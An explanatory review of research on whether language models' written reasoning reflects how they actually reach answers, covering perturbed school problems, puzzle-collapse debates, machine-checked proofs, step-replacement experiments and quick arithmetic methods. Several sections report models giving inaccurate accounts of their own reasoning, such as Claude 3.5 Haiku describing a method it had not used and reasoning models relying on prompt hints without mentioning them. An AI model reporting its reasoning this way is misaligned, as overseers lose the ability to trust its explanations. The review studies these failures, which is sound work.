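A right answer doesn't show that a model reached it by the reasoning it wrote out. The written steps may not follow from one another, and even if they do, the answer may not depend on them. When a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on written multiplication worked on problems of an unfamiliar size, most of its right answers came after at least one wrong step. Claude 3.5 Haiku, when asked how it had added 36 and 59, described a method it had not used.

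### School problems with new numbers or extra clauses

Most tests check only the final answer. One of the best known is GSM8K, a set of more than 8,000 school word problems. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of its test questions into templates so they could change the names and numbers while keeping the reasoning the same. They made 50 versions of each question, giving 50 sets of 100, and tested 25 models that wrote out their steps.

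Scores varied across sets by more than 12 percentage points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Mirzadeh and colleagues see this as a sign that the models match patterns instead of reasoning formally. But chance alone could produce a spread this wide. If a model had an independent 80% chance of getting each question right, its best and worst scores on 50 such sets would typically be about 18 points apart.

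Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original 100 questions than they typically did on the new sets, perhaps because some of the originals had leaked into the training data. The difference was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama3-8B. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names.

Accuracy fell the most, by up to 65%, when Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer. For example, a problem that asks how many apples someone picked might mention that five of them were small. Showing the models worked examples with similar clauses did little to help. A model would fail in this way if it had learned to use every number in the question, a shortcut that works well on school problems because they rarely contain unnecessary numbers. These results are for models from 2024 and may not hold for current ones.

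Zhao and colleagues added clauses that changed the answer. They chose 50 GSM8K problems that involve adding several amounts and gave each up to six more amounts to add. For example, a problem about boxes of crayons gained four boxes with six green crayons each. They tested ten open-source models, including some tuned for mathematics, and all ten became less accurate as the number of clauses grew.

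The written steps show where some answers went wrong. One model correctly listed nine amounts but then added one 48 twice, which gave 640 instead of 592. Other models left an amount out. Zhao and colleagues compare these mistakes to the mixed-up numbers that their small transformers produced when sorting, but acknowledge that the resemblance doesn't prove a common mechanism. Small errors add up over longer problems whatever the method, so the decline in accuracy alone is weak evidence of a shortcut.

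### Puzzles in which a program checks every move

The solution to a puzzle such as the Tower of Hanoi is a list of steps, so a program can check each one. The Tower of Hanoi starts with n disks of different sizes stacked on one of three pegs. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

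Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave this and three other puzzles to reasoning models (models that write long reasoning before they answer), including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. These models did better than ordinary models on medium-sized puzzles, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero on larger ones. Claude was almost perfect with five disks and began to fail at around eight. As the puzzles neared the size at which accuracy collapsed, the models started to write less reasoning, although they were far below their output limit. Including the solution method in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that such models may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

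*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, blamed the design of the tests. The clearest mistake was in River Crossing, where actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, so the models were given zero for not solving impossible problems. Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases in a revised version but kept their conclusion, because the models mostly failed with only three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 crossings.

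Lawsen also argued that the models reached the limit on output length or cut their answers short to avoid reaching it. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for a solution with 12 disks. Eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens, so the limit can't explain failures there. Models do sometimes cut a long list short deliberately, and Lawsen quotes one that did. But the moves listed before the cut would still be correct, whereas Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move with eight disks typically came around move 40 of 255.

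When Lawsen instead asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models did very well, though there were only a few trials. This shows that they could state the method, but it is weaker evidence that they could follow it for 32,767 moves, particularly since the program is a standard textbook exercise that they could have memorised.

Small errors may explain much of the collapse. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so even a constant error rate per move makes the chance of a perfect solution drop suddenly. The table shows this probability if errors are independent.

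| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% accuracy per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | almost 0% | 2% |

*A model of errors in transformers* tested this explanation by asking models for only the first moves of a ten-disk solution, with the disks labelled in random order so that a memorised solution would not work. Accuracy fell as the number of moves increased, roughly matching a formula for how random errors accumulate. The paper takes this as evidence that the errors do not come from a failure of reasoning.

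A constant error rate doesn't fit all the results, however. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with 12. It also failed after about four crossings in River Crossing, although it could make 31 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models had seen few of them.

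In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position reached so far. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, so the length of a single answer was not the main obstacle. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, starting to struggle at four disks. They often made legal moves back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

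In River Crossing, Gemini reliably solved puzzles with 100 actor-agent pairs and a boat for four, but it often failed with five pairs and a boat for three. The larger puzzle is easier because one pair can ferry all the others across, one pair at a time, without separating any actor from their agent. This takes 197 crossings, but they repeat one simple pattern. The smaller puzzle has no such pattern and requires a search. The length of a solution is therefore a poor measure of how much reasoning it needs.

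Later tests found the same pattern in newer models. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle. Accuracy was high on easy versions but fell rapidly, often abruptly, beyond a level of difficulty that depended on the puzzle. Utsho and colleagues argue that a model following an algorithm would get worse gradually, so a sudden collapse indicates pattern matching, but the table shows that this inference doesn't hold for the Tower of Hanoi.

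*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar collapse on a different task, built from circuits of adjustable depth. Without tools, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 10 of 10 problems at depth 15 and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 6, but the accuracy of both collapsed at much greater depths. Letting them write and run code greatly reduced the collapse. A program can repeat an operation thousands of times without error, so the model only has to write the program correctly.

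### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematical proofs are a much harder test of whether models can produce long chains of valid steps. In Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, each step has to follow by fixed rules from definitions, axioms and results already proved. The checker rejects a proof with even one invalid step. A model can't pass by using a shortcut to guess whether a theorem is true, because it has to supply the whole proof.

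On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI reported that Alpöge found the proof with Claude (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

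This proof shows that a model can produce a very long chain of valid steps, at least when a mathematician guides it and a program checks its work. If one line in a million were wrong, a proof of 17 million lines would contain about 17 errors, any of which could invalidate it. But someone writing in Lean can check each part and fix whatever the checker rejects, so errors don't have to accumulate. The models in the puzzle tests, by contrast, had to get every move right with no feedback.

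The number of lines is a poor measure of reasoning depth. Michael Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed a later version with only 76,000 lines. Alpöge also did some of the work. He described guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

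A checked proof also doesn't show how anyone found its steps. The checker processes only the finished text, so the result is the same whether the model derived a line from the previous ones, remembered it from a textbook, or tried a thousand candidates and kept the one that worked. A partial rule that is often wrong can still produce useful candidates if something else filters out the failures. The proof is equally valid however the model found it, so mathematicians can rely on it without knowing what happened inside the model.

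### Replacing a written step

Finding out whether an answer depends on the written steps requires an experiment that changes the steps. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, did this with small transformers trained on problems with one intermediate step, such as

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96.

All calculations keep only the remainder after division by 97, so −1 becomes 96. To test a trained model, the researchers replace the 18 with a random number, such as 50, and let the model finish. If it works from the written step, it calculates 50 − 19 and answers 31. If it skips the step and works from the original problem, it still answers 96. The main measure is

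share unchanged = problems with the same answer after the replacement / all problems.

A share near 0 indicates that the model uses the written step, and a share near 1 that it ignores it.

When the training data contained no errors, the models used the written step, although working directly from the original problem would also have given the right answer every time. Wang and colleagues attribute this to simplicity bias, since finishing from the written step takes one operation and solving the original problem takes two. In support of this, models trained on problems with three operations were less likely to skip the written step.

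Errors in the training data changed whether the model used its written steps. In one experiment, the researchers corrupted 1% of the original problems and 10% of the written steps but left the final answers correct. The model first learned to use the written step, which gave the right answer about 90% of the time. Later, for a period, it spread its probability almost evenly over all answers whenever the problem and the step disagreed. It finally learned to ignore the step, which raised its accuracy to about 99%. Training rewards accurate answers, so it will favour skipping a step if the step is less reliable than the problem. A five-layer network switched to ignoring the step much sooner than a three-layer one.

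### When a factor gives the answer away

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues looked at problems in which part of the question can reveal the answer. The problems had the form (a − b) × c or (a + b) × c, and the written step replaced the bracket with its value, d. Calculations kept only the remainder after division by 38. If c is 0, the answer is 0 whatever a and b are, so the model doesn't need to work out d. They compared all the test problems with those in which c was 0, 2 or 19.

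On the problems with these factors, replacing the written step had less effect on the model's probabilities. The model was also more likely to reach the right answer after writing a wrong step. Wang and colleagues conclude that shortcuts encourage skipping. (The main text gives the share of unchanged answers as lower on these problems, which would mean less skipping, but this is probably a slip, because the appendix and the conclusion point the other way.)

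This comparison has a problem when c is 0. In that case d × c is 0 for every d, so a model that always used the written step would also give the same answer after the replacement. The table shows how often this would happen for each factor.

| Factor c | Possible answers | Share unchanged if the model always uses the step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 19 | 0 or 19 | 50% |
| 2 | The 19 even numbers | 5% |

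The average for these factors is about 52%, compared with about 8% for all factors. A model that never skipped a step would therefore seem to skip far more often on the problems with a shortcut. The same objection applies to right answers after wrong steps, since a wrong d times 0 is still 0. Skipping may well have increased, but the experiment would need to show an increase beyond this baseline. When the factor is 19, the experiment could replace an even d with an odd one, which always changes the product, but when the factor is 0, no replacement can reveal which method the model used.

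The factor 2 is also a strange choice. It makes the answer even, but so does every other even factor, and the answer is 0 only about 5% of the time.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Researchers can put a cue that points to an answer in a large language model's prompt. Wang and colleagues describe work by Turpin and colleagues (2023) in which such a cue, for example a remark that a famous professor favours option C, led models to choose that option whether or not it was right. The models then wrote reasoning that supported that choice.

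Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning models mention the hints they use in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked each question with and without a hint. If a model switched to the hinted answer, they counted the hint as used and checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned it. For most models and types of hint, the reasoning mentioned the hint at least occasionally, but often in fewer than 20% of these cases.

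When a model uses a hint without mentioning it, its written account is incomplete. The steps in the account may still have affected the answer, because the model might use the hint to choose between options it also considered in the text. These tests also use questions that a model can answer without much reasoning, since the hint supplies an answer. When a model can't answer without writing out steps, as with the invented facts about Russ and his spouse, the answer has to depend more on the text.

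### Quicker methods that are valid

Skipping steps can be valid. To multiply 98 by 34, a person might calculate 100 × 34 − 2 × 34 = 3,332, which is quicker than long multiplication and just as exact. This is a shortcut only in the everyday sense, because it always gives the right answer. It requires noticing that 98 is close to 100, and it saves no work on numbers that aren't close to a round one.

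In *SenseMath*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use such methods when they help and avoid them when they don't. Their 4,800 multiple-choice problems cover eight kinds of quick method, including rounding, cancelling and ruling out options by their last digit. Each problem has a version where the method works well, one where it helps a little and a control where it should not help. The five models tested were small or fairly old: OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen3 models with 8 and 30 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B.

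When four-digit problems had a good quick method, models asked to reason step by step used one in only 20% to 39% of their answers. A prompt that encouraged intuition and easy calculations raised this to 68% to 86%. With 16-digit numbers, the models used quick methods 37% to 59% of the time even without encouragement. The encouraging prompt raised GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy by up to 15 percentage points on problems with a good quick method. It did not help the two models with 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3-8B became 8 to 10 points less accurate on the other two versions of the problems.

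GPT-4.1-mini classified answers as using a quick method or not from their text alone. The rates therefore describe what the models wrote, and a model that wrote out a long multiplication could still have found some digits another way.

The models were much worse at recognising when a quick method would not help. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-8B answered yes for every control problem when asked whether they could solve it significantly faster with mental arithmetic or a clever observation. The best model, Llama-3.1-8B, answered no for 21% of them. When the models wrote their own pairs of problems, one with a quick method and one without, only 2% to 24% of the pairs passed all the checks. The models often used numbers that looked round but were still hard to multiply, such as 4,800 × 2,100.

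Some of the control problems do have quick solutions, however. One asks for 33 × 87 and offers 3,031, 2,973, 3,187 and 2,871. The product must end in 1, because 3 × 7 = 21, and must be divisible by 3, because 33 is. Only 2,871 meets both conditions, so the other options can be ruled out without calculating the product, which Zhuang and colleagues consider impossible. Another control, 47 × 40, is easy to do by working out 47 × 4 and adding a zero. A model that answered yes to these problems would have been right, so the low scores on the controls make the models look worse at judging when a quick method applies than they are.
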